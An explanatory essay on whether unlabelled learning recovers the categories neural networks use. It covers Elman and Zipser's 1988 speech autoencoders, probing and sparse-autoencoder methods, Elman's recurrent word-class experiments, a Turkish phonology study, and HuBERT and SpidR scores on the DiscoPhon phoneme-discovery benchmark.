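# How far unlabelled learning recovers the categories a neural network uses

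## What it means to recover a network's categories

In unlabelled learning, a neural network is trained on data for which no one has supplied the right answers, such as speech recordings without transcripts or text without notes on its grammar. Networks trained this way can develop internal distinctions that match ones people already draw, and others that nobody has named. Linguists want to know how closely the distinctions match because it bears on whether their categories are in the data or only in their theories. The question also matters to researchers trying to work out what large AI models compute.

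The problem arose early in speech research. A sound wave varies smoothly and has few visible boundaries, yet listeners report a string of separate sounds. By the late 1980s, researchers had proposed at least eight levels of description between the wave and the word, including the syllable and the phoneme (a speech sound that distinguishes words, such as /b/ in "bat" against /p/ in "pat"). In *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, Jeffrey Elman and David Zipser (1988) considered all of these reasonable candidates but complained that no one had derived them "in a canonical way, from the speech data itself". The word "canonical" suggests that the data alone should determine the answer. They proposed letting a network learn from recordings and then examining what had formed inside it.

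### A network for syllables

One of their data sets serves as a running example. A male speaker recorded 505 tokens of nine syllables: [ba], [bi], [bu], [da], [di], [du], [ga], [gi] and [gu]. For each token, a computer measured the strength of the sound in 16 frequency ranges at 20 successive moments, so each token became a list of 320 numbers between 0 and 1.

The network consists of units, each of which outputs one number, its activation. The 320 input units simply hold the numbers for one syllable. Each of them connects to every unit in a middle layer, the hidden layer, which in these experiments had between two and ten units, and each hidden unit connects in turn to every output unit. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant of its own, and then squashes the total:

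activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a total of 4 gives about 0.98 and a total of −4 gives about 0.02, so a unit with a large positive or negative total is almost fully on or off. A layer's activations form a vector, so with six hidden units, each syllable becomes a point in six-dimensional space.

A label is the answer a person attaches to an example, in this case "this is [ba]". In the labelled version of the task, the network has nine output units, one for each syllable, and the target is 1 for the correct unit and 0 for the other eight.

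Training starts from random weights and uses backpropagation. The network computes an output for a syllable, and the procedure subtracts it from the target to get an error for each output unit. It then changes each weight into an output unit in proportion to that unit's error and to the activation of the unit feeding the weight. Next it passes the errors back through the same weights to calculate each hidden unit's share, and corrects the weights below in the same way. Elman and Zipser ran more than 100,000 such cycles. Even when the outputs have labels, the labels don't specify what a hidden unit should represent. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, held that the ability to create useful new features distinguished the procedure from earlier, simpler methods.

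### Learning without labels

Backpropagation needs a target, but a person doesn't have to supply it. Elman and Zipser also trained networks to reproduce their own input, with 320 output units to match the 320 input numbers. They called this identity mapping, and such a network is now usually called an autoencoder. A hidden layer as wide as the input could simply copy it, but with six hidden units the network has to find a short code from which it can rebuild the syllable. It can do that only because the sounds are regular. The network learns what its hidden units represent without labels, although people chose the number of hidden units and cut the recordings into syllables beforehand.

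The other common target is a part of the data that the network has not yet seen. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) studied an Elman network, which received a string one symbol at a time and had to predict the next. The strings came from a finite-state grammar, a simple machine that moves among a fixed set of states and emits a symbol at each move. When the researchers grouped the hidden activations by similarity, they found that the activations encoded the information about the whole path through the grammar that mattered for prediction, although the network had received only the symbols. Today's language models learn from the same kind of task, predicting the next piece of text.

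### Three meanings of recovery

"Recovering the categories" can mean finding the distinctions people use, such as vowel versus consonant. It can also mean finding the causes that generated the data. In the syllable recordings, these include the movements of the speaker's tongue and lips, his rate of speech, and the noise in the room. Elman and Zipser did not try to hold the last two constant. A third meaning is finding the variables a network itself computes with, which are the internal quantities its output depends on.

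These can differ even in the small example. If a fan had been running during half of the recordings, an autoencoder would have to reconstruct the hum along with the syllable, and a hidden unit that tracked the fan would help. That unit would correspond to a real cause of the data but not to any phonetic category. Listeners also hear the same consonant /d/ before [a], [i] and [u], although its sound pattern differs greatly before each vowel. A method that groups recordings by similarity might form nine groups, one for each syllable, and so recover exactly which syllables the speaker was producing without finding /d/.

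*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes networks that encoded a human category even though it did not help with their task. The networks were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only past-tense pairs, about 70,000 of them, so tense could not help predict the answer. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that learns from labels to read a category from activations, to tell past from present in the networks' sentence vectors. The probe was right 78 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did about equally well on networks trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a further comparison on the full training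 data, the probe's accuracy was only 60 to 63 per cent for networks that started from random word vectors.

A method can also miss a variable that the network depends on. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that classifies each input by two features at once. A weighted sum of the inputs is enough to determine the easy feature. The hard one depends on combinations of inputs, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network classified unseen examples perfectly on both features, in both cases by a linear classification from the final hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature only around 5 per cent. The example comes from an earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which defines this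 figure as the share of the variation in the activations explained by the feature's value alone.

Principal component analysis, a standard unlabelled method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, showed clear clusters for the easy feature but no clear trace of the hard one. Any learner scored on how much variance it reproduces could miss the hard feature in the same way. Leaving that feature out entirely would lower the learner's score by perhaps a twentieth, but the network would fail at one of its two tasks without it.

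Researchers do not always use separate terms for these meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. It uses "feature" for a model's representation of a concept that humans can interpret, and acknowledges that researchers have done little work on concepts that humans cannot interpret. A wider sense of "feature" suits the question of recovery better, covering any variable that a network represents internally, whether or not people have a name for it.

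To judge whether a variable is the network's own, we can use a working standard that Lampinen and colleagues adopt from neuroscience. It requires, first, that an observer can reliably read the information from the system's activity and, second, that changing the activity changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. In the past-tense networks, tense met the first condition fairly well, but there was no reason to expect it to meet the second on the task they were trained for.

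### One network or two

In 1988, Elman and Zipser trained an autoencoder on unlabelled speech and then examined the hidden units of that same network. All of the output passed through those few units, so the network used any distinction found in a unit, unless the weights leading out of that unit were close to zero.

Current research usually starts from a trained model, often a large language model. Researchers run text through it and record the activations in one of its layers. They then train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce these activation vectors without labels. A sparse autoencoder has many hidden units, only a few of which are active at once. The model under study does not change during this training. It may have learned from labels itself, because only the second network has to learn without them.

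The second learner's data are the model's activations, which the model's own computation produces. Finding the causes of the data is therefore much the same as finding the model's variables, which is a large part of the method's appeal. The drawback is that the second learner's hidden units are not part of the model, so each one is a hypothesis about the model that needs its own check. If an expected category doesn't turn up, the model may never have represented it, or the second learner may have missed it.

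Elman and Zipser built an early network that, like today's sparse autoencoders, learned without labels from the activations of a finished network. They first trained an autoencoder with 20 hidden units on raw sound, 5 milliseconds at a time, and froze its weights. They then collected its hidden activations over 20 successive slices and gave these 400 numbers to a second autoencoder with ten hidden units. They wanted features that covered events longer than 5 milliseconds and were not trying to explain the first network.

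### Readable from a layer, or carried by a unit

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe to study what each layer of a network contributes. The probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Because it learns from labels, it can find only the categories that someone has thought to label. It is therefore useful for checking the results of unlabelled learning but cannot replace that learning.

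A category that a probe can read from a whole layer may have no unit to itself. For example, two hidden units might encode the consonant, with activations (1, 0) for /b/, (0, 1) for /d/ and (1, 1) for /g/. A probe can identify /g/ by checking whether the sum of the activations exceeds 1.5. It can identify /b/ by checking whether the first activation minus the second exceeds 0.5, and /d/ by subtracting the other way round. These probes are always right, but the first unit is on for both /b/ and /g/, and the second for both /d/ and /g/, so someone inspecting the units one by one would not find a unit for any of the three consonants. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic when it responds to distinct concepts in this way and influences behaviour connected with each of them. A probe learns from labels which combination of activations to compute, whereas a learner without labels has to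 pick out that combination from all those the layer allows.

A direction is intermediate between a single unit and a whole layer. It is a fixed pattern of proportions across the units, such as "the first up and the second down by the same amount". A category has its own direction if the strength of that pattern in the activations measures how strongly the category is present, and if adding the pattern changes the network's behaviour accordingly. A single unit is the special case in which the pattern involves only that unit. Barez and colleagues explain when to expect this case. Where a network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, like the squashing function above, the individual units matter to the computation, and one of them may well represent a category. Language models also have a residual stream, a running sum that passes from layer to layer, where no such function acts.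 One could rotate its axes without changing what the model computes, so there is no reason to expect single units to represent categories there, which is why current work searches for directions.

The two-feature network of Lampinen and colleagues shows the gap in a trained system. A linear probe can read the hard feature from the last hidden layer, because the network's own final step does the same. But most of the units respond to the easy feature, and even in units that carry information about the hard feature, the easy one tends to explain more of the activity.

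Readability is also a weak claim by itself, because the probe can do some of the computation needed to identify the category. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy reflects its own capacity as well as the information in the layer, and that researchers disagree on the remedy. Some want the simplest possible probe, so that its success can be attributed to the layer, while others want the most powerful one available, because a weak probe underestimates the information there. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) discusses the extreme case, which neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but it would not follow that the retina recognises objects. Similarly, the 320 input numbers already contain all the information about a syllable that any later layer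 can contain, so a strong enough probe could identify the consonant from the input alone.

Elman and Zipser used a kind of probe when they trained a labelled network to name the nine syllables from the hidden activations of an unlabelled one. The labelled network had eight hidden units of its own, so a good score would show that the information had survived the coding, but not which of the two networks had formed the categories. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison that later researchers devised for this problem, which is to train the same probe on random labels as well and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scored 90 per cent on consonants and 85 per cent on random labels, researchers would learn very little about the layer from it.

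## The 1988 speech experiments

Elman and Zipser trained networks on their nine syllables first with labels and then without. The tidiest hidden units in the study came from the labelled networks, but these units are easy to mistake for products of unlabelled learning.

The syllables are hard to tell apart because the sound of each consonant changes with the vowel that follows. A speaker says [b], [d] or [g] by blocking the flow of air with the lips, the tip of the tongue or the back of the tongue and then releasing it, and the mouth is already moving towards the vowel at the release. A computer located the release in each of the 505 recordings, about 56 per syllable, and kept 64 milliseconds of sound starting just before it. Every syllable therefore reached the input units in the same position, so the networks did not have to locate its start.

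### Networks trained with labels

Elman and Zipser used half of the recordings for training and the other half for testing. Besides the network with nine outputs, they trained two with three outputs each, one for the vowels and one for the consonants. They counted an answer as correct only if the right output unit exceeded 0.5 and all the others stayed below 0.5. The networks had between two and six hidden units and learned to label the training half without error. On the test half, they got 16 per cent of the syllables wrong, 1.5 per cent of the vowels and 7.9 per cent of the consonants.

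Adding random noise to the training data made the results worse, but noise proportional to each value improved them. Elman and Zipser replaced every input x by x + xr, where r was a random number between −0.5 and 0.5, so strong frequencies could change more than weak ones. Error rates on undistorted test recordings then fell to 10 per cent for syllables, 0.3 per cent for vowels and 5 per cent for consonants. Multiplying the success rates for vowels and consonants (0.997 × 0.95) gives the accuracy of about 95 per cent that they quote for a recogniser built from both. They thought the noise helped mainly by blurring accidental details of single recordings, which a network might otherwise learn instead of the phonetic differences.

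A finer set of labels produced the result that impressed them most. They took two 32-millisecond pieces from each recording, a consonant portion from the start and a vowel portion beginning 150 milliseconds after the release. This made 18 types, such as the [d] of [di] or the [u] of [gu]. They gave each type a random nine-digit binary code as its label, then trained a network with six hidden units on the 1,010 pieces for a million cycles.

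In the finished network, unit 4 was on for all nine consonant types and off for all nine vowel types. Unit 1 was on only for the [d] of [da], [di] and [du], although those three sounds differ a good deal acoustically and nothing in the training indicated that they belonged together. Other units were harder to interpret alone. Unit 2 was on for [g] before all three vowels but also for the vowel [i], so one had to check unit 4 as well to know which the network had received.

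Both clean units, the one that separated consonants from vowels and the one for [d], came from training with labels. Neither category was among the labels, so Elman and Zipser could fairly call the grouping spontaneous. But training with labels required the network to keep 18 phonetic types apart and let it discard everything else about a recording, such as how fast the man spoke or the noise in the room. A network trained to copy its input isn't required to separate the types, and it can't freely discard those other details.

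Later work on deeper networks suggests the same conclusion. Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, found units strongly selective for phonetic features in every layer of a network trained with labels to recognise phonemes. Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016), in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, compared training on labelled and unlabelled speech. They concluded that phonemic invariance, a stable response to a phoneme despite variation in its sound, depended on the labels.

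### The same syllables without labels

Elman and Zipser objected to labels partly because a child who learned speech sounds from labels would have to know which label went with which sound before having learned the sounds. Training a network to copy its input avoids this circularity. They trained their copying networks on the same recordings for about 150,000 cycles.

For one of these networks, with six hidden units, they published a chart of each unit's average activation for each syllable. Unit 3 came closest to matching a category, the vowel [a]. It was strongly on for [ba], [da] and [ga] and off for the syllables with other vowels, although its activation also carried some information about the consonant.

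Units 2 and 4 sorted the syllables by consonant. Each was on quite strongly for two of the three consonants and off for the third. If they were off for different consonants, the pair would identify all three, like the two-unit code for /b/, /d/ and /g/ described earlier.

Unit 1 responded to a mixture of sound types that did not match any recognised phonetic category, although its activation correlated strongly with which syllable the network received. Elman and Zipser wrote that units 5 and 6 represented "some feature that is not easily described".

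So three of the six units matched a phonetic distinction at least roughly. None separated vowels from consonants, and none could have, since every input was a syllable containing one of each. The abstract is easy to misread on this point, because Elman and Zipser write there that the unlabelled networks had units that corresponded to "such traditional distinctions as vowels and consonants". The units in the chart distinguish one vowel from the other vowels, or one consonant from the other consonants. The unit that distinguished consonants from vowels belonged to the 18-label network.

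Training again from different random weights produced different units of the same general kinds. Sometimes a unit stood for a single vowel or consonant. Mixed units like unit 1 appeared more often, and puzzling ones like units 5 and 6 were also quite common. Elman and Zipser suggested that several networks trained on the same data might together provide a richer representation than any single one. They gave no counts, so we can't tell how much two runs had in common, and researchers began to measure this only later.

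They also noticed that the fewer hidden units a network had, the more strongly the units correlated with sound types. A likely reason is that a very narrow layer can encode only the largest differences among the recordings, which were mostly differences of vowel and consonant because one man spoke all nine syllables. Additional units can encode whatever else reduces the error, including speech rate and background noise. If that is right, the strong correlations are partly due to the choice of recordings. With many speakers in the set, the largest differences might have been between voices.

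Copying alone does little to make a network reserve a unit for a category. In *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images*, Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987) trained the same kind of network, with 16 hidden units, on 8-by-8-pixel patches of a photograph. They found that the units contributed about equally, whereas principal components differ enormously in how much variance they carry. They conjectured that the units covered the same space as the leading principal components but were rotated relative to them. In a purely linear network, the copying task does leave that rotation arbitrary.

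### Boundaries from reconstruction error

The unlabelled networks still needed someone to cut the speech into syllables first. Elman and Zipser wondered whether a trained network could do the cutting itself. They strung recordings of the nine syllables together in random order and moved the sequence past the input units one time step at a time, with learning switched off. At every step they computed the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between input and output. A complete syllable filled the input once every 20 steps. At the other steps, the input held the end of one syllable and the beginning of the next.

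The copying network's error fell to a recognisable minimum each time a syllable was exactly aligned in its input. Training had fitted the weights to patterns that begin at a consonant's release, so the network reproduced such patterns with little error. A pattern shifted by one step still resembles them and produces only slightly more error, but one that straddles two syllables produces a larger error because it resembles nothing in the training set. Elman and Zipser imagined running two networks in parallel, where a minimum in the copying network's error would signal a second network, trained with labels, to name the syllable.

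The result is narrower than the abstract's claim that the networks could "recognize and delineate sounds in continuous speech". The network had learned where syllables begin from recordings that all started at that point, so it was recovering a division that people had already chosen. The test material was also easier than real speech, in which each syllable blends into the next. It consisted of separate recordings joined end to end, which Elman and Zipser called pseudo-continuous.

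### Fifteen minutes of running speech

To avoid the cutting, they recorded a man reading aloud for 15 minutes. He read the ten digits, the 500 most frequent words in a standard corpus of American English, a phonetically balanced list of 100 words, and a passage of prose. The new network had 640 input units (20 time slices of 32 frequency ranges each), eight hidden units and 640 output units. Its input covered about an eighth of a second and could start anywhere in a word. Pilot runs took about two weeks on a VAX minicomputer, so the researchers moved to a Cray supercomputer, where they trained the network for a million cycles on a corpus of about 140,000 different patterns.

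The hidden units' activations held steady for roughly a syllable before changing. Elman and Zipser found it difficult to say what the units represented, so they tested how much information the activations preserved. They passed the nine syllables through the trained network and recorded the eight hidden activations at 70 successive time slices, which gave 560 numbers for each syllable. A second network, trained with labels, then learned to name the syllables from these numbers.

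The network that identified the syllables had an overall error rate of 13.5 per cent, with 10.4 per cent false rejections and 3.1 per cent false acceptances. Most of the errors came from [ga], and without that syllable the rate was 5.8 per cent. Elman and Zipser found this encouraging because the coding network had received neither labels nor boundaries, yet its features let the other network identify most of the syllables.

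The figures are hard to interpret, however. It is unclear from them whether the labelled network was tested on new recordings, as the earlier ones were. The coding also compressed the sound less than the step from 640 numbers to eight suggests. Successive inputs overlap, and each time slice adds only 32 new numbers, so over time the reduction is fourfold. The labelled network received 560 numbers covering almost half a second of sound, whereas the first labelled networks received 320 covering 64 milliseconds. Its success is evidence that the eight features preserved the differences between syllables, but not that they grouped the sounds into anything like phonemes.

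### From the raw waveform

All of these experiments used a Fourier transform to convert the sound into strengths at different frequencies before the network received it. Elman and Zipser wanted to assume as little as possible about how speech should be described, so in their last series they gave a network the digitised wave itself. Its 50 input units held 50 successive samples, or 5 milliseconds of sound. It had 20 hidden units and 50 outputs, and they trained it on one four-second sentence, "This is the voice of the neural network".

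The output was also a waveform, so they could play it through a loudspeaker. They judged the quality to be high, and the correlation between input and output was 0.96. They then trained the network again on four minutes of the longer recording and tested it on the sentence, which was not in the new training data. The speech came out somewhat degraded but still quite understandable.

To see what the hidden units had learned, they made spectrograms, which show sound energy over time and frequency, of the output from single units. The spectrograms didn't look like those of single sine waves, so the network had not learned the Fourier transform. Most of the units they examined responded in the frequency regions that matter for speech, often in similar ways, and a few were distinctly different. This is a kind of adaptation to speech, but 5 milliseconds is too short to contain a phonetic category.

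They trained the second autoencoder on the first network's activations for one repeated syllable, [ba]. After about 800,000 cycles, patterns across its ten hidden units were "apparently associated with syllable onsets". They gave no measurements, and a recording of a single repeated syllable contains few other events that the patterns could be associated with.

### Weaknesses of the design

Elman and Zipser called the whole series preliminary. Linguists had often assumed that much of the apparatus for representing language must be innate, because the speech a child hears seemed too poor to supply it. The experiments showed that one fairly simple procedure can extract a great deal of structure from a small sample of speech, and Elman and Zipser took this as a reason not to insist on innateness. They did not claim that people learn this way, and the experiments don't show that they do. Their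 argument also depends only on there being some useful structure in the sound. The experiments were not suited to testing the stronger claim that unlabelled learning recovers phonetic categories.

One man recorded all the syllables, so the syllable networks were never exposed to differences in pitch and quality between speakers' voices. Human listeners recognise a [d] despite such differences.

The researchers also judged the matches by eye, from charts of averages. An average activation of 0.5 for [bi] could mean that the unit was half on for every recording or fully on for half of them. A unit that tracked speech rate might look much the same for all nine syllables, and units 5 and 6 may have been of this kind. The researchers also had no numerical standard for how closely a unit must follow the vowel to count as "vowel-like".

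Three decades later, Shain and Elsner (2019), in *Measuring the Perceptual Availability of Phonological Features During Language Acquisition*, measured how closely the clusters learned by autoencoders matched phoneme categories in English and Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa. The clusters partly matched. In both languages, the autoencoders recovered some phonological features well, including the one that distinguishes approximants, sounds such as [w] and [l]. They recovered others less well, such as the one for aspiration, the puff of breath after some consonants. Shain and Elsner concluded that learners must eventually supplement the cues in the sound with knowledge of words and of permitted sound sequences.

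The experiments also needed an untrained network of the same size as a control, and Elman and Zipser did not report one. A unit that is simply on or off for each of nine syllables can show 2⁹ = 512 patterns. Leaving out the two in which it never changes, six patterns depend only on the vowel and six only on the consonant. If all 510 patterns were equally likely, a unit would match a phonetic distinction about once in 43 tries, and three rough matches among six units would be striking. Matches are more likely than that because syllables that share a vowel also share much of their sound, so even a hidden unit with random weights will tend to respond to them alike.

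They also did not test what the units do. Unit 3 very probably contributed something to the output, but it may not have contributed the vowel. They could have tested this by setting its activation to 0 while the network was copying [ba] and checking whether the output moved towards [bi] or [bu].

### Predicting the next item

Elman soon gave up the fixed input window. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) points out that such a window makes the same pattern look different when it arrives slightly later. A person can see 011100000 and 000111000 as the same event at two moments, but as vectors they are far apart. Elman replaced the window with the recurrent network already described, which receives a copy of its previous hidden activations along with each new item. The network also needed a different task, because it could copy each item while ignoring the order. Predicting the next item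 requires using the order.

In one experiment the network read 200 simple sentences as a stream of 4,963 letters without spaces. Its prediction error was high at the first letter of a word and fell as the remaining letters became easier to guess. Changes in error marked boundaries, as in the speech study, but this time nobody had cut up the training material. The boundaries were a matter of degree, and Elman noted that the network could take a frequent sequence of words for a single unit, as small children do with set phrases.

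For the experiment on word classes, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a 29-word vocabulary, using templates such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun. Each word was a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so no word resembled any other, and only word order could reveal the classes. After six passes through the text, Elman averaged the 150 hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and grouped the averages by similarity.

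The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs. It divided the verbs by whether they need an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with humans separate from animals. These were largely the classes the program had used to build the sentences, so Elman could compare the network's categories with the ones that had produced the data, which he couldn't do with recorded speech. The network represented its categories in the pattern across the whole hidden layer, and Elman warned that a single unit might mean nothing in isolation.

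The tree alone does not prove that training created the classes. Elman credits Tony Plate with the objection that averaging could produce them without learning. The hidden activations depend on the preceding words, and nouns of one class tend to follow the same words, so their averages would be similar even in an untrained network. Elman therefore grouped all the individual activation vectors, more than 27,000 of them, and reported that the same tree emerged and that no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch.

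In another experiment, he replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", without further training, and "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The input unit for "zog" had never been on during training, so backpropagation had never changed the weights leading out of it. The word's place in the tree could only have come from the surrounding words. But those words acted through trained weights, so an untrained network would still be needed to separate the effect of training from the effect of averaging.

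Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, ran such a check for the grammar task that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had used. He gave a network with two hidden units random weights and passed through it every string of up to eight symbols that the grammar allows. The hidden activations clustered without any training. In such a network, each symbol typically maps the possible activations into a smaller region, so strings that end in the same symbols produce similar activations. The last two symbols determine the state in this grammar, so the clusters matched the grammar's states. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, agreed that the clusters are already meaningful before training when the initial weights are small. Kolen's result does not show that Elman's noun and verb classes would also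 appear without training, but a cluster tree from a trained network is weak evidence of learning until it is compared with one from the untrained network.

A study of Turkish is less open to this objection. Rodd (1997), in *Recurrent Neural-Network Learning of Phonological Regularities in Turkish*, trained four recurrent networks, with two to five hidden units, to predict the next phoneme in a list of about 600 words. Each of the 28 phonemes had its own input unit, so the input did not encode any similarities between them. She then presented the phonemes one at a time and recorded how each hidden unit responded. In an untrained network, these responses would depend on a separate random weight for each phoneme, and the chance that the weights for all eight vowels would be higher than those for all 20 consonants, or all lower, is less than one in a million. In the trained network with two hidden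 units, one unit responded most strongly to vowels and the other to consonants.

The categories depended entirely on where phonemes occur, and phonemes belonged to them by degree. The network treated /p/ as the most vowel-like consonant, although it sounds nothing like a vowel, because another consonant followed it in 32 of its 55 occurrences, as usually happens after a vowel. With five hidden units, the network had separate units for front and back vowels, which speakers form with the tongue towards the front or the back of the mouth. This distinction helps with prediction because most Turkish words contain only front vowels or only back vowels.

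Rodd also came closer to testing what the hidden units do by following their weights to the output and checking the predictions. Two steps after the back vowel /a/, the output was 6.73 for the back vowel /ı/ and 0.01 for the front vowel /i/ on her frequency-adjusted scale. After the front vowel /e/, it was 0.07 for /ı/ and 3.29 for /i/.

She found the results remarkably consistent across random starting weights, unlike those of the speech networks. But she had set the error level for stopping training so that the networks would reliably reach these solutions. When training stopped at a higher error, what the networks learned depended on the starting weights.

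Her larger networks were also harder to interpret. With three hidden units, one unit represented which consonants can occur next to each other. Larger networks predicted such sequences too, but they used several units to do it. In the network with four hidden units, one unit showed no obvious grouping of phonemes and seemed to switch on and off as vowels and consonants alternated.

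## Phonemes in present speech models trained without labels

The longest recording Elman and Zipser used was 15 minutes of one man reading aloud. Researchers now train networks on far more unlabelled speech, sometimes tens of thousands of hours from many speakers, so a network can no longer learn the peculiarities of one voice as if they were part of the language. The best-known current models learn by filling in missing stretches of sound, whereas the 1988 networks learned by copying their whole input.

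### How HuBERT learns

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) addresses three difficulties: an utterance contains many sounds, the network isn't given a list of them, and they vary in length without marked boundaries. The method generates labels automatically from the recordings, trains a network on these labels, and then uses that network to make better ones.

Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, retrained the standard version of HuBERT and reported its settings. A program first describes each short slice of sound, or frame, by 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), numbers that summarise the shape of its spectrum, and by figures for how those numbers are changing. The k-means algorithm then sorts the frames into 100 clusters. It places 100 centre points, assigns each frame to the nearest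 one, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats. Each frame's label is the number of its cluster.

A network then learns to predict these labels. Its first layers turn the raw waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and a 12-layer transformer, the type of network also used in language models, combines information from across the utterance. The training procedure hides stretches of at least 200 milliseconds, and the network has to work out the cluster of each hidden frame from the sound around it. For a hidden frame in cluster c, the error is:

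loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, e_c)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(x, e_k)/τ) ]

Here x is the network's output for the frame, e_k is a vector the network learns for cluster k, sim is the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles), and τ is a constant. The sum is over all clusters. The loss is small if the output points towards the vector for the correct cluster and away from the others.

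The researchers then make new labels by running the recordings through the trained network and sorting its sixth-layer activations into 500 clusters. A second network starts from random weights and learns to predict the new labels in the same way.

The first clusters are crude and don't correspond to phonemes. Hsu and colleagues say that HuBERT depends mainly on the clusters' consistency and much less on their quality. Each hidden stretch is long enough for about three phonemes, so the network can do well only by learning which sounds tend to occur together, much as Elman's networks had to learn which words tend to occur together to predict the next one.

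HuBERT's final layers contain more information about phonemes and words than those of wav2vec 2.0, a similar model that learns its labels during a single training run and uses a different loss. Huo and Dunbar traced much of this difference to HuBERT's second round of training, which uses new labels made from the network's own activations. That round strengthened the final layers' correlation with phoneme and word identity and weakened their correlation with speaker identity. Giving HuBERT wav2vec 2.0's type of loss changed little. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as both HuBERT rounds together still resembled HuBERT after its first round.

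They hypothesise that the middle layers emphasise whatever helps with prediction, and clustering those layers turns that emphasis into the next network's target. They give two reasons why the emphasis would fall on language rather than the speaker. Engineers designed MFCCs to separate linguistic information from the speaker's voice, and each training example contains only one speaker, so the network never has to compare voices. HuBERT learns without labels, but its first targets come from MFCCs, which people chose because they suit speech recognition.

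### Twelve unfamiliar languages

*DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for discovering a language's phonemes from unlabelled speech. It covers 12 languages, six for developing a system (German, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian) and six for testing it (Basque, English, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Wolof). The system must not have encountered any of these languages before. It receives ten hours of untranscribed speech in each and has to assign a discrete code, called a speech token, to every frame.

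Poli and colleagues tested two HuBERT models and two models of a newer design, SpidR, which Poli, Luthra and colleagues introduced in *SpidR* (2025). One model of each design had learned from about 8,000 hours of speech in 3,966 languages. The other had learned from about 6,000 hours in far fewer languages, with much more speech in each. The researchers then continued the unlabelled training on the ten hours. In the main test, each model had a vocabulary of 256 tokens. HuBERT's tokens came from k-means, and SpidR's from output layers that the model uses for prediction during training.

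Labels enter only in the scoring. The first score, PNMI, is the share of the information about phonemes that the tokens carry:

PNMI = I(phonemes; tokens) / H(phonemes)

H = −Σ_i P(i) log P(i)

I = Σ_i,j P(i, j) log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i) is the share of frames that belong to phoneme i, P(j) is the share with token j, and P(i, j) is the share with both. H measures how uncertain the phoneme is without the token, and I measures how much the token reduces that uncertainty. Suppose the task were to identify the nine syllables of 1988, all equally frequent, and each token revealed the vowel but nothing about the consonant. The token would reduce nine possibilities to three, and PNMI would be log 3 / log 9, or 50 per cent.

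PNMI does not fall when several tokens share one phoneme. It would be perfect if every frame had its own token, so the benchmark fixes the number of tokens.

The second score is the phone error rate. (A phone is a speech sound, whether or not it distinguishes words.) Each token stands for the phoneme with which it most often coincides, and this converts the tokens into a sequence of phones to compare with the reference:

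phone error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / phonemes in the reference

Insertions are the only type of error with no upper limit, so they can push the error rate above 100 per cent. If someone says "bat", /b æ t/, and the tokens yield /b p b æ e æ t/, every correct sound is there in the right order. But the four extra sounds, divided by the three in the word, give an error rate of 133 per cent.

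In a harder version of the test, the system has only as many tokens as the language has phonemes, plus one for silence, and each phoneme must have its own token. The averages for the six test languages, after the additional ten hours of training, were:

| Model and earlier training | PNMI, 256 tokens | Phone error, 256 tokens | Phone error, one token per phoneme |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 3,966 languages | 54% | 114% | 192% |
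| HuBERT, fewer languages | 58% | 98% | 179% |
| SpidR, 3,966 languages | 65% | 65% | 133% |
| SpidR, fewer languages | 64% | 62% | 137% |

The lowest error in the harder test was 120 per cent, from a SpidR model without the additional ten hours. None of the baselines therefore came close to producing a phoneme inventory, even though the benchmark supplied the number of phonemes, which linguists often find hard to settle.

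The scores also varied widely between languages. The SpidR model with the lowest error in the 256-token test had error rates ranging from 41 per cent in Basque to 96 per cent in Mandarin. The reference is imperfect, because a program derived it from standard pronunciations and it omits distinctions such as Mandarin tones.

### Extra sounds and wrong categories

Poli and colleagues found that 69 per cent of that SpidR model's errors were insertions, 28 per cent were substitutions and 4 per cent were deletions. At an error rate of about 62 per cent, that is roughly 43 extra sounds, 17 wrong ones and two or three missing ones for every 100 phonemes. About four phonemes in five therefore had a correct match in the output. This figure is somewhat high because extra sounds give the scoring procedure more chances to find a match.

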